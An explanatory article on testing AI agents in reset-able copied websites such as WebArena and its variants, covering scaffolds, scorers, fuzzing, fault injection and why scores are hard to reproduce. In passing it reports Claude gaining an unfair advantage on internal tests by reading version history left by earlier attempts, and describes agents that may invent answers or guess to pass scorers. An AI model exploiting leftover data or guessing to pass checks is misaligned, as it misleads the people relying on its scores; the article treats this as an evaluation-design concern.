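# Sandboxed environments and fuzzing for testing AI agents, and why the results are hard to reproduce

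## What an agent test consists of, and what it means to repeat one

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it take actions over many steps, such as clicking through a website, editing files or querying a database. Developers test agents by letting them act in a controlled copy of the environment where they would work and then checking what they did. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. The score is usually the share of tasks completed. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and outsiders use them to compare agents from different companies. The comparison makes sense only if a second team running the same test would get about the same score, and that depends on details the score alone does not show.

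### One task from reset to score

One task in WebArena, a benchmark made of copied websites that can be reset, uses the administration pages of an online shop. The agent has to give the number of successful orders for each month of 2022, written as the month's number, a colon and the count.

Before the attempt, the tester puts the shop into a known state. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) packed each website, with its database and the software it needs, into a container, which is a package that starts in the same state on any machine. To reset the shop, the tester deletes the running container and starts a new one from the original package, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The shop and everything else the agent acts on during the test make up the environment. Because the shop is a copy with no connection to a real store, the environment is also a sandbox, which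 means that what the agent does there affects nothing outside the test.

A separate program, the harness, starts the environment, runs the agent, enforces limits and records the result. It opens a browser already logged in as the shop's owner and gives the agent its instruction. The agent receives its first observation, a description of the current page. This can be a screenshot, but Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a text list in which every link, button and field has a number. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) contains such a list from the same administration pages, recorded for a related task about best-selling products. In that list, the menu link "REPORTS" is number 1312. The agent's action is to click 1312, which opens a menu of report types, and the next observation contains the new links.

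A language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the scaffold, has to turn that text into actions such as clicks. The scaffold consists of prompts, tools, memory and the loop that feeds results back to the model. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides one turn of the loop into five operations: the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what is relevant from memory, has the model propose an action, checks that the action is valid, and executes it. Executing the action changes both the environment and the memory for the next turn.

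*Plan-and-Act* (2025) traces the order-count task through such a loop. Its scaffold divides the work between a planner, which writes numbered steps, and an executor, which turns them into actions on the page. The executor opens the reports menu, chooses the report on orders, types the first and last day of 2022 into two date fields, picks "Month" from a drop-down list and clicks "Show Report". The next step, to analyse the results, is too vague to execute, so the planner rewrites it each time more of the table comes into view. It notes four months, then six more after the executor scrolls down, and the last two after another scroll. The ninth and final action is a message giving the order count for each of the twelve months. The full record of the attempt, with model output, actions and the environment's responses, is called the trajectory.

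The scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent succeeded. Counting the orders doesn't change the shop's data, so the scorer only needs to check the agent's final message. For text answers like this, Zhou and colleagues wrote a reference answer and compared the agent's answer with it in one of three ways: they required the two to be identical, required the agent's answer to contain the reference, or had a second language model judge whether the two meant the same. When a task requires a change, such as a new post or a deleted review, their scorer inspects the page or the database. The AI company Anthropic explains why in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, using a flight booking as an example. An agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

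Even the answer to a task this simple can be disputed. According to a tip for agents in *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder benchmark on the same websites, the orders report form lets users count only orders with a specified status. The agent in *Plan-and-Act* did not change that setting, so whether it counted *successful* orders depends on which orders the form includes by default and how the person who wrote the reference answer interpreted the word.

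A run is one pass of an agent through all the tasks in a benchmark. The most common summary is pass@1, the probability that the agent completes a task in a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. A single run gives only an estimate of pass@1, and the estimate varies from run to run.

### Why a question-and-answer test is easier to repeat

In a test made of written questions, the model's answer to one question doesn't change the next question. To repeat the test, a second team needs the files of questions and answers and access to the model. The model's replies may still vary, but a mistake on one question doesn't affect the others.

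An agent test has no such file of inputs, because after the first step the agent's own actions partly determine what it reads next. Zhou and colleagues write the next state as sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the state of the websites at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and T is the way the websites work. They treat T as deterministic, so the same click in the same state always leads to the same page. But the model usually draws the action at random from several plausible candidates, which depend on the instruction, the current observation and every earlier action and observation. Two attempts that start in the same state can therefore diverge at the first click. After that, they differ in both the page on display and the history the model takes into account, and both affect every later choice. On the shop's product page, for example, clicking "REPORTS" opens the menu that leads to the order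 counts, while the browser's back button leads to the dashboard, which has different links and numbers.

If the agent has a 95 per cent chance at each of the nine steps of doing what it did in the recorded attempt, the chance that it repeats the whole sequence is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. Over thirty steps, the chance falls to about 21 per cent. A different sequence can still succeed, since an agent that opens the wrong report can go back and open the right one. But the second team would then be studying a different trajectory, which can fail in places where the first one could not.

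An agent's actions in one task can also affect later tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that many of their tasks only involve reading, so testers need not reset the shop after each one. But the account in the administration pages has full permission to make changes. If an agent cancels an order by mistake while looking something up, the correct count for that month may no longer match the reference answer, and the next agent could be marked wrong for giving the correct count. Data left by earlier attempts can also help an agent. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier attempts. The company advises starting every attempt from a clean environment.

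### Three senses of "repeating" a test

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer science, distinguishes three meanings of repeating a result. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines them by who does the work and whose artifacts (the software, scripts and data behind a study) they use.

- Repeatability: the same team, with the same set-up, can obtain its own result again.
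- Reproducibility: another team can obtain the result with the first team's artifacts.
- Replicability: another team can obtain the result with artifacts that it has developed entirely on its own.

Older computing papers may use the last two words the other way round. ACM swapped the two definitions in 2020 to match the rest of science (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*).

A laboratory that wants to check a rival's score needs reproducibility. The score applies to a specific agent, environment and scoring rule, and only a test with the same parts can confirm or refute it. If the rival has published the model's name but not the scaffold, the laboratory has to write its own, which moves the test some way towards replication. If it then gets a lower score, it cannot tell whether the rival's number was wrong or its own scaffold was worse. Replication is the better test of a broader claim,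 for instance that a model is good at office work whatever program surrounds it. If teams with independent scaffolds and independent tasks all find the same thing, the finding does not depend on one set of prompts.

Neither check requires identical numbers. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, since superseded, required agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with no difference large enough to change a paper's main claims. For agents, repeatability therefore comes first, because a team that does not know how much its own score varies between runs has no basis for setting a tolerance and cannot tell whether a gap between its score and a rival's is meaningful.

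### The layers that can vary

Eight parts of an agent test can differ between two teams or between two runs by the same team. The table shows each part for the order-count task.

| Layer | What might differ | What a tester can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider has updated the model behind the same product name | Record the exact version, or use a model that anyone can download and keep |
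| Sampling | The model picks "Sales" at the first click in place of "Reports" | Lower the randomness setting; make several runs |
| Scaffold | One prompt explains where to find the order report, another does not | Publish the prompts and the code |
| Environment | An earlier task has left a cancelled order in the shop | Reset before each task; archive the container |
| Tools | The browser software reports a date field differently after an update | Fix software versions; simulate or record the replies |
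| Scorer | One scorer accepts "January: 11", another only "01:11" | Use a program where possible; publish it |
| Machine | A slow server has not finished the report when the agent reads the page | State the hardware; watch for failures that many attempts share |
| Budget | The harness stops the agent after 30 steps, or after 70 | Publish every limit |

The model is the part of an agent test that the tester controls least. Commercial providers give their models version names but also update and withdraw them, so *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (2026) treats its scores as snapshots in time. Once a provider has withdrawn a version, nobody outside the company can reproduce a score obtained with it. Models that anyone can download avoid this problem, which is why *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, used only such models.

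A model picks each next piece of text by a random draw, called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 to encourage exploration, and added a run of one model at 0 to help others replicate their results. At 0 the model should always take the most likely continuation, but the output can still change because computers round the results of arithmetic. The order in which a chip adds up a long list of numbers therefore affects the last digits, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the provider processes together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) summarises earlier research that traced differences at temperature 0 to these causes. A rounding difference matters only when two continuations are almost equally likely, but this happens many times in a long trajectory.

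The tester's own computer is also part of the machine layer. Anthropic warns that a memory shortage can make many attempts fail together, which looks like a weakness in the agent.

A scaffold can supply much of a task's solution in its prompt. The agent in *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) receives written tips for the shop's administration pages, including how to produce a report: open the reports menu, choose a type, select the options and click "Show Report". Those are most of the steps in the order-count task. *WebChoreArena* also gives its agents tips for each site, taken from OpenAI's set-up for WebArena. Giving tips is legitimate, since a new employee would get instructions too, but an agent with the tip and an agent without it are taking different tests, even if the same model drives both. To isolate the scaffold's effect, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) held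 the model, the tasks and the simulated customer constant and changed only the setting that selects the scaffold.

A team trying to repeat a test may be unable to set up the same environment. *Web$hell* (2026) used only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified, an audited version of WebArena, because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require could not be downloaded. Live websites make this problem worse. *Web$hell* also had to drop questions from another benchmark, WebWalkerQA, because their source pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer.

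Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as a search engine, a calendar or a weather service, and real ones give different replies on different days. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining difference between attempts comes from the model. This makes the test less realistic, because the agent never has to cope with a service that is down.

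A scorer that is a language model adds variation of its own. In LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool use, the scorer writes a new list of key points for each task every time it runs, then judges the agent against that list. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that two evaluations of the same task may therefore use different criteria. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separated the scorer's variation from the rest by running the scorer several times on the same trajectories and comparing the spread in scores with the spread across complete new runs.

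The limits on an agent's steps and text are part of what a test measures. Zhou and colleagues stopped an agent after 30 steps, or earlier if it repeated an action more than three times on the same page or produced three invalid actions in a row. *Beyond pass@1* allowed 70 steps and capped input at 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt and each tool reply at 4,000 characters. Nine actions fit within either step limit, but an agent that first explores three wrong menus may need the larger one. A cap on reply length can also cut off the last rows of a long table.

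### Fuzzing and fault injection

Two other methods deliberately change part of a test. The first is fuzzing, which means automatically generating many inputs and recording the ones that make the software fail. For the order report, a fuzzer might generate several hundred requests with unusual date formats, reversed date ranges or misspelt months, and keep the ones that lead to an error or a wrong count.

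Fault injection means deliberately making the environment or a tool fail to see how the agent responds. For example, the harness could return an error page when the agent clicks "Show Report", and the trajectory would show whether the agent tries again, gives up or invents the report's twelve numbers. A second team can repeat such a test only if it has the exact inputs or faults and knows the step at which each one occurred. Even then, the agent may take another route and never reach the page where the fault was set to occur.

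## WebArena: copies of websites that can be reset

A tester needs control of a website to inject a fault into it or to repeat somebody else's test on it. Testers don't have that control over live sites, which may block an agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. The sites' owners may also rewrite pages or change settings between tests. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena to avoid these problems. Some earlier benchmarks avoided them by using simplified pages. Others stored only the pages that came up during data collection, so an agent got stuck if it tried a route nobody had recorded. WebArena's sites are complete working programs, so an agent can take any route through them.

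### The sites and their data

The researchers looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and chose the four kinds of site that stood out: shops, forums, platforms where programmers share code, and content management systems, which site owners use to edit their sites. They built one site of each kind from open-source software and loaded it with data.

The shop sells about 90,000 products in more than 300 categories, with prices, pictures and reviews taken from real online shops. It runs on Magento, Adobe's e-commerce software. The content management system is Magento's administration side, with the sample data from the official guide, and is where the order-count task takes place. The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and holds 127,390 posts in 95 sections. Zhou and colleagues sampled from Reddit's 50 largest sections and picked others by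 hand, many about cities in the north-eastern United States, so that a task could combine the forum with the map. The code platform is a copy of GitLab with 300 projects. They sampled most of the projects by a method favouring popular ones, and took the rest from the least popular tenth to include small personal projects.

The map uses data from OpenStreetMap but covers only the north-eastern United States, because storage was limited. The Wikipedia site is an offline copy that the paper dates to May 2023, but the installation instructions, as reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, point to a file labelled May 2022. A second team would have to find out which copy the first team used before comparing answers that depend on Wikipedia.

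On each main site the agent is already logged in as a particular person. In the shop it is a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, on GitLab a programmer who maintains several popular projects, and in the administration pages an owner with full permissions. Some tasks, such as answering "When was the last time I bought shampoo", make sense only because the account has a history.

The packages are large because each container includes all of a site's content. *Environments*, a documentation page from ServiceNow, the software company behind WebArena Verified, lists the original packages at 117 GB for the shop, 107 GB for the forum, 155 GB for GitLab and 19.9 GB for the administration pages, or about 400 GB before the map and Wikipedia. ServiceNow later cut these four packages to a total of about 76 GB with the same content. Size matters for repeating a test because keeping several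 attempts separate requires several copies of the sites.

### How far the sites are deterministic

Formally, WebArena is a tuple ⟨S, A, O, T⟩. S is the set of possible states of the websites, including everything in their databases. A is the set of actions, which come in twelve kinds, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, switching tabs and going to an address. O is the set of observations, and T: S × A → S gives the next state from the current state and action. The agent has no direct access to the state. It receives an observation with the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current page as HTML, a screenshot or the numbered text list called an accessibility tree. A reward function computes the score from the full sequences of actions and states.

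The assumption that T is deterministic is reasonable for one click in one fully specified state, since each site's own program defines T. But a tester who runs all 812 tasks rarely has a fully specified state. The installation instructions say to reset the sites after evaluating all 812 tasks, so the five-hundredth task starts from whatever the previous 499 attempts left behind. Two agents can therefore see different pages on the same task even if T is deterministic. Resetting one site before every task would remove this problem, but each reset can take up to a minute, which could add more than 13 hours to a run.

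An easier remedy is to fix the order of the tasks. BrowserGym, a software library that gives many web-agent benchmarks a common interface, includes a list of which WebArena tasks must wait for which others. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) explain in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* that the list keeps one task from corrupting the sites for another. The list can account for changes that a task asks for, but not for an agent's mistakes, such as deleting the wrong review.

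Running the tasks in order also limits how many can run at once. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues can usually run 20 tasks in parallel on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a large server, but only two to four with WebArena's dependencies. If a tester ignores the dependencies, the order in which changes reach the database depends on how fast each agent works. The same problem would arise on a public copy of the sites, so the installation instructions reserve the demonstration sites for browsing and tell testers to set up their own copies.

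The formal description leaves out time. The transition function T takes a state and an action, but a real page needs a moment to load, and what the agent sees depends on when the harness reads it. *WEBSERV*, which presents a system for training web agents, lists this among the faults of existing environments, saying that they act without waiting for the page or the network to settle and so produce non-deterministic results. Waiting for the page to settle before each observation reduces the problem, but two harnesses with different waiting rules may still show their agents different pages.

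The map adds another source of variation. The agent sees one website, but until February 2026 the map needed five separate containers, according to *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's project page for the audited version. If one container has failed or is still starting, a correct search can return nothing, and the trajectory will look like the agent's failure. ServiceNow has since put the map into a single container, but this is still a test version. ServiceNow's *environment control* describes a small control program that the company also built into each site's container. A harness can use it to check that the site is working and to reset it.

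A tester can check the assumption of determinism by replaying an earlier attempt without the model. BrowserGym's companion software includes an agent that repeats the recorded actions and displays the differences between the old and new prompts. Since the actions are identical, a difference in the first few steps points to the sites, the browser software or the timing. Later differences are less informative, because one early difference can alter the rest of the attempt. The companion software also records the version of every package used. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues note that freezing those versions permanently would make attempts easier to repeat but would also block bug fixes and security updates.

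### 812 tasks from 241 templates

The researchers explored the sites and then wrote the tasks themselves. Each task had to require more than one or two actions and include parts that could be swapped. For example, "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" became a template with two blanks for the site names. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, an average of 3.4 per template.

Tasks from the same template are related, so the 812 tasks provide less independent information than 812 unrelated tasks would. Tasks from one template can still differ greatly in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" requires the agent to make its own copy of one project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, requires it to find and copy every project. GPT-4 completed all the tasks for only four of the 61 templates analyzed.

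Some tasks are impossible on purpose. In one, the agent is told to find the shop's contact number, which the site doesn't give, so the correct answer is "N/A". These tasks test whether an agent reports that it can't find something or makes up an answer.

### How the scorer decides

For tasks that ask for information, Zhou and colleagues had two people write the reference answer independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. The strictest of the three ways of comparing answers is exact_match. One task that uses it asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations. The agent has to open the order list in the administration pages, find the cancelled orders and count them by customer. The reference is "Samantha Jones", so that answer scores one, but a full sentence containing the name would score zero.

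In a task scored with the looser rule, must_include, the agent gets the telephone number 8015551212 and must find the customer's name and email address. The scorer checks for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", in any order and with any words around them. An answer with only the name fails, but one that pasted in the whole customer list would pass without identifying which customer has that number.

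The rule that relies on a language model is called fuzzy_match. In one task, the agent compares the walking and driving times between two places near Pittsburgh. The reference answers are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min", but an agent might reasonably write "2 hours 58 minutes" or "2:58". The scorer sends the question, the reference and the agent's answer to gpt-4-0613, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from June 2023. The prompt presents the task as grading a student and allows the verdicts correct, incorrect and partially correct. Only "correct" scores one, so an agent that swaps the two times should fail even though both numbers appear in its answer.

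To check tasks that end on a certain page or change something, a program has to inspect the sites. For "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" (proposed code changes waiting for the user's review), the program compares the address of the last page with that of the correctly filtered list. Another task is to post a question on the forum about whether one needs a car in New York. The program finds the latest post, checks that its address belongs to the New York section, and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the post. The agent may take any route to the form, but it has to use that phrase. Because the program checks the latest post, a second agent that posts at the same moment could interfere with the result.

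These rules score the outcome and let the agent reach it by any route, which is an advantage over benchmarks that compare an agent's clicks with a recorded list. But the reference answers and required phrases may be wrong, and the audit behind WebArena Verified found errors in both the tasks and the scoring.

The fuzzy rule depends on a commercial model, gpt-4-0613. If OpenAI withdraws it, later teams will have to use another model as scorer, and their results will no longer follow the original rule exactly. Only 82 tasks, about 10 per cent of the benchmark, need the model. In 49 of them the answer is a date or a length of time, and the model only has to recognise different ways of writing it. Zhou and colleagues tested gpt-4-0613 and a later version of GPT-4 on 1,800 generated examples of this kind, and neither made a mistake. In the other 33 tasks, or 4 per cent of the score, a replacement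 would have to judge meaning in a wider sense. The researchers also checked a mixed sample of 40 examples by hand, and the original model's judgements matched theirs on 39. A change of scorer is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of ten points between two laboratories, though it could account for one or two.

A model's withdrawal makes results even harder to reproduce when the model is part of the agent. One early WebArena agent used the first version of GPT-4 that could read images to judge whether an attempt had succeeded, and tried again if it had not. OpenAI retired that version in December 2024, according to Steel.dev, a company that provides browser software for agents and keeps a list of WebArena results. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can now run the original agent.

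### Results from 2023 to 2026

In the original paper, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41 per cent of the tasks. Its prompt left out an instruction to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 scored 11.70 per cent, the equivalent of 22 fewer tasks, because it wrongly gave up on more than half of the tasks that could be done. Without the instruction, the share of impossible tasks that the agent recognised fell from 78 to 44 per cent, but these tasks are a small part of the benchmark.

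The human score of 78.24 per cent comes from five computer science students, who tried one task from each of 170 templates and succeeded on 133. With so few tasks, the sampling error alone is about six points either way, and the students did not attempt all the tasks given to the agents. Half of their failures came from misreading the instruction (for instance, giving a distance when the task asked for a time), leaving out part of the answer or not finishing.

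By 2026 the best agents had come close to that figure. The table gives the three highest scores on Steel.dev's list, followed by three later results from agents whose models anyone can download.

| Agent | Model | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTactix | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.3% | February 2026 |
| OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro and a specially trained Qwen model | 71.6% | January 2026 |
| ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% | December 2025 |
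| Kimi K2.5, without external tools | Kimi K2.5 | 58.9% | February 2026 |
| WebChallenger | GLM-4-32B and a small vision model | 56.3% | June 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, compressed version | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 50.9% | October 2026 |

In all six cases the developers tested their own system. The first score also leaves out 13 tasks that the WebTactix team marked as not applicable. If all 812 tasks are counted, its 594 successes give a score of 73.2 per cent, which is still the highest and is within the sampling error of the human result.

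Of the top three results, WebTactix's is the easiest for another laboratory to check, because its code is public and DeepSeek-V3.2 can be downloaded. But the code calls the model by a general name that the provider can reassign to newer versions, so a team that runs it today may test a different model. OpAgent's result is harder to check because Steel.dev could not find a public copy of the trained Qwen model that locates items on the page. ColorBrowserAgent's code and trajectories are public, so others can inspect what happened, but a new run depends on GPT-5 remaining available.

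The list also allows a rough comparison of scaffolds, because four entries use the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model scored 13.05 per cent with WebArena's original type of prompt, 19.2 per cent with a scaffold that searches through several possible actions, 23.5 per cent with BrowserGym's standard agent and 37.2 per cent with a scaffold called WebPilot. The teams worked separately and may also have used different step limits and server set-ups, so the scaffold may not explain the whole 24-point gap. Even so, knowing only that a result is for "GPT-4o on WebArena" is not enough to predict which of these scores to expect.

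### WebArena-Lite

Running all 812 tasks is slow and expensive, so many teams use a smaller set. WebArena-Lite, from the benchmark collection *VisualAgentBench* (2024), has 165 tasks. Its makers dropped every task that involves more than one website and repaired 30 tasks with implausible scoring conditions by hand. They also published 1,186 worked examples for training, recorded on the same websites. If an agent is trained on these examples, its score is weaker evidence of how well it would perform on an unfamiliar shopping site.

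*WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on an agent with memory, says it uses WebArena-Lite because many of the original tasks cannot be performed, since people completed only 78 per cent. The original paper does not support this reading. Zhou and colleagues attribute half the human failures to misunderstandings and incomplete work, and describe the rest as attempts that went off target. The repairs to 30 tasks are a better reason to prefer WebArena-Lite, though some scoring problems remain.

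In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people check the automatic scorer's verdicts. They tested GPT 5.5 in a scaffold that reviews the effect of each action and keeps a written memory, both with and without a guide to the steps for each task. Reviewers then checked the failed attempts against the state of the sites, screenshots and final answers, and changed a failure to a success only where this evidence showed that the agent had done what the task required.

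| Scaffold | Step limit | Successes by automatic scorer | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 of 165 | 58 of 165 |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 of 165 | 61 of 165 |
| Memory | 25 | 43 of 165 | 57 of 165 |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 of 165 | 63 of 165 |

The scorer had missed between 9 and 14 successes in each setting, or 5 to 8 percentage points. It often rejected a correct answer for its format or failed to detect a change the agent had made. The errors also affect comparisons. According to the automatic scorer, the memory agent completed six fewer tasks when it was given ten more steps. After review, the difference was one task, so most of the apparent harm came from the scoring.

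The corrected figures are also biased, because the reviewers looked only at failures, so any attempts that the scorer had wrongly accepted still counted as successes. The benefit of the guide remains uncertain. With 25 steps, it turned 20 failures into successes but 14 successes into failures, and a net gain of six tasks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### What the copies leave out, and WebArena-Pro

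WebArena keeps its starting state fixed by leaving out things that agents meet on the real web. Its sites have no CAPTCHAs, their page designs don't change, and nobody else posts on the forum unless another test is using it. There is only one shop, one forum and one code platform, so an agent that has learned the menus of the Magento shop may do well without being able to use a different shop. The original sites also have no attackers or deliberate network failures, which later tests such as DoomArena and WAREX add.

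*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these limits with a new set of copies. It has 300 tasks on 20 applications, including stand-ins for Slack, Spotify, Figma and Airbnb. Nine of the applications are existing open-source programs, and eleven are custom sites the team built with help from AI. Each task has its own template, 96 tasks involve more than one application, and 79 require the agent to use audio or video.

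The main change that improves repeatability is a fresh container for every task. The harness starts the container, waits until the site is ready, logs in and opens the starting page. A mistake in one task can no longer affect the next, and tasks can run in parallel in any order. Testers still have to choose how long to wait for a page in the middle of a task. Two teams may also have different packages, because the published ones are labelled "latest" and a publisher can move that label to a newer version. A careful tester would therefore record the exact package as well.

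The scorer breaks each task into written criteria and passes the task only if the agent meets all of them. Where possible, a program checks each criterion first, for example by looking in the database. If the expected result is unambiguous, the program's result is final. Otherwise, if the criterion fails, another program looks for patterns in the agent's actions, and then a language model checks the criterion. A pass at any stage counts. This lets the scorer accept correct solutions that the programs were not written to recognize, but it also gives a wrong solution several chances to pass.

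Kerboua and colleagues chose Qwen 3.6 27B as the language model for scoring because anyone can download it and keep it unchanged, which avoids the difficulty with gpt-4-0613. It agreed with human reviewers on 89.5 per cent of the criteria, about the same as two larger models. However, agreement was 96.9 per cent on trajectories from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.1 per cent on those from two other models. These figures are rough because there were only about 130 criteria per agent, but they suggest that a fixed scorer can be repeatable and still score some agents more accurately than others.

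An early abstract of *WebArena-Pro*, published by the machine-learning conference ICML, gave a best score of 37.0 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of 50 steps. The full paper of November 2026 gives a best score of 62.3 per cent, reached by both OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. Codex and Claude Code are scaffolds made for programming, connected to a browser for this test. Part of the remaining difficulty is deliberate, because the team discarded candidate tasks that a test agent solved at the first attempt.

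In the full paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 29.3 per cent with BrowserGym's standard agent and 48.0 per cent with OpenCode, another programming scaffold. The containers, tasks, scorer and nominal limit of 50 steps were the same. Across eight model set-ups, 52 per cent of the standard agent's failed attempts had used all 50 steps, compared with under 15 per cent for the programming scaffolds. The programming scaffolds could also run commands and edit files, and looking at a page did not count as a step for them. Kerboua and colleagues warn that such differences cannot generally be attributed to the model or the harness alone, and they recommend repeated runs to show how much of a gap is due to chance.

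## WebArena Verified: correcting the tasks and the scoring

A WebArena score can be wrong even after a perfect reset of every site, because a task's instruction, reference answer or scoring rule may be faulty. These faults cause false negatives, where the scorer fails an agent that completed the task, and false positives, where it passes one that did not. Amine El Hattami and colleagues at ServiceNow (2025) audited all 812 tasks for these faults. Their corrected benchmark, WebArena Verified, keeps the websites but changes the instructions, reference answers and scorer.

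### Faults that a reset leaves in place

Some instructions have more than one reasonable reading. Task 10 asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km by road of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a page on the new task format, reports that agents interpreted "full address" differently, which made their answers hard to score consistently. One agent from the public leaderboard gave the road, town, county, state, postcode and country of Buffalo-Niagara International Airport. The new version removes the ambiguity by asking only for each airport's name, state and postcode, but this agent would still fail because it found one airport and the corrected reference lists two.

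A reference answer can be wrong even if the instruction is clear. For example, the makers of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary desktop programs, had marked a task about customising the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible because the editor's own settings were not enough. They had not thought of installing an extension, as they explain in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The benchmark would therefore have failed an agent that found this solution and passed one that gave up.

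Text matching can reject a correct answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a WebArena agent that was marked as failing even though it correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten on books, that recommended a single book. Of the 23 failed WebArena attempts the study checked, five (22 per cent) were false negatives, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 10 to 42 per cent. The study found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures in WorkArena, a benchmark whose scorer checks the state of the software, but that sample is also too small to rule out an error rate of around 10 per cent.

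The looser scoring rules of Zhou and colleagues can accept wrong answers. For example, must_include can accept a pasted customer list. The language model behind fuzzy_match can also make mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a question about how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the language model marked this correct.

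### A structured answer

WebArena Verified requires every agent to finish with a short structured record instead of a free-form sentence. The record contains the type of work (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), a status, any retrieved data and an explanation if something went wrong. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* demonstrates this with task 108, which closely resembles the order-count task and asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent marks the work as retrieval and the status as success, and returns five pairs of a month and a count.

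The status field removes one source of false positives by requiring the agent to report success. A scorer that checks only the page will pass an agent that runs out of steps while it happens to be on the right page. But the field for the type of work can create new false negatives. If the task is "Open my todos page" and the agent opens the page but labels its work as retrieval, it fails.

According to ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks*, the original scorer could reward an agent that answered "N/A" to an impossible task after hardly looking. WebArena Verified requires the agent to choose the right error code from five, including "not found" and "permission denied". ServiceNow reasons that a guess among M codes succeeds about one time in M, which would be one in five here. Real guesses probably succeed more often, since "not found" is the obvious choice for a missing telephone number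 whether or not the agent has searched for it.

The codes also overlap. In ServiceNow's examples, a user who lacks the administrator role needed to delete a project gets "permission denied", while a user whose role can't open the billing page directly gets "action not allowed". An agent could correctly conclude that a task is impossible and still fail because it chose the wrong code.

### Comparison by data type

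Before comparing an answer with the reference, the new scorer converts each value to a standard form for its type, such as a date, a sum of money or a web address. In task 108, the agent wrote "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The scorer converted these to full month names in lower case and the counts to decimal numbers, then required an exact match. An agent can no longer pass by pasting in a whole list, because the extra items make its answer differ from the reference.

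WebArena Verified does not use a language model for scoring. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes two changes that made this possible. The developers specified the structure of the answer in the instruction where it could be fixed, and they rewrote questions that were too open for that. One original task was, "What are the main criticisms of this product? Please extract the relevant sentences." In the new version, the agent has to give the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check that answer exactly, but the task is easier in one respect because the agent no longer has to recognise criticism in the text of a review.

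It is still unclear which orders count as "successful". Task 107 asks for the same monthly counts as task 108, but for May to December 2022, and its revised instruction specifies only the format of the list.

### Checking changes through network traffic

For tasks that change something, the original scorer inspected the page or the database after the attempt. El Hattami and colleagues' abstract also describes checks of the stored state, but the released software makes these checks indirectly. The harness records the traffic between the browser and the website, and the scorer searches it for the request that should have made the change and the site's response code.

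According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, such a rule can require a certain address, certain values in a submitted form, a response code, or the page the agent came from. For a sales report on February 2023, for example, the rule can require the first and last day of the month as dates and ignore the session number and request time, which differ between attempts. Because none of this depends on a page's layout, ServiceNow can update a website without rewriting the scorer.

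A recorded request is weaker evidence than the database. Some websites return a success code with a page that shows an error in the form. An agent might also make the right change, then undo it, and still pass if the scorer accepts any matching request in the recording. The tester can set the scorer to check only the last request, but then an agent that finishes the task and clicks once more may fail.

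Some tasks have no traffic check. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, each task has exactly one check of the final answer, and tasks that only retrieve information may have no other checks. When that is the only check, an agent that guesses the right number gets the same score as one that found it.

### Scoring a run again without the websites

The recording uses the HTTP Archive format (HAR), a standard for logging web traffic. For each task, the first laboratory saves the recording and the agent's structured answer. A second laboratory can then install ServiceNow's scorer and run it on the two files, without needing the websites or the agent's model. The result shows the original answer, the standardised answer and the reference side by side, so anyone can see where a comparison failed.

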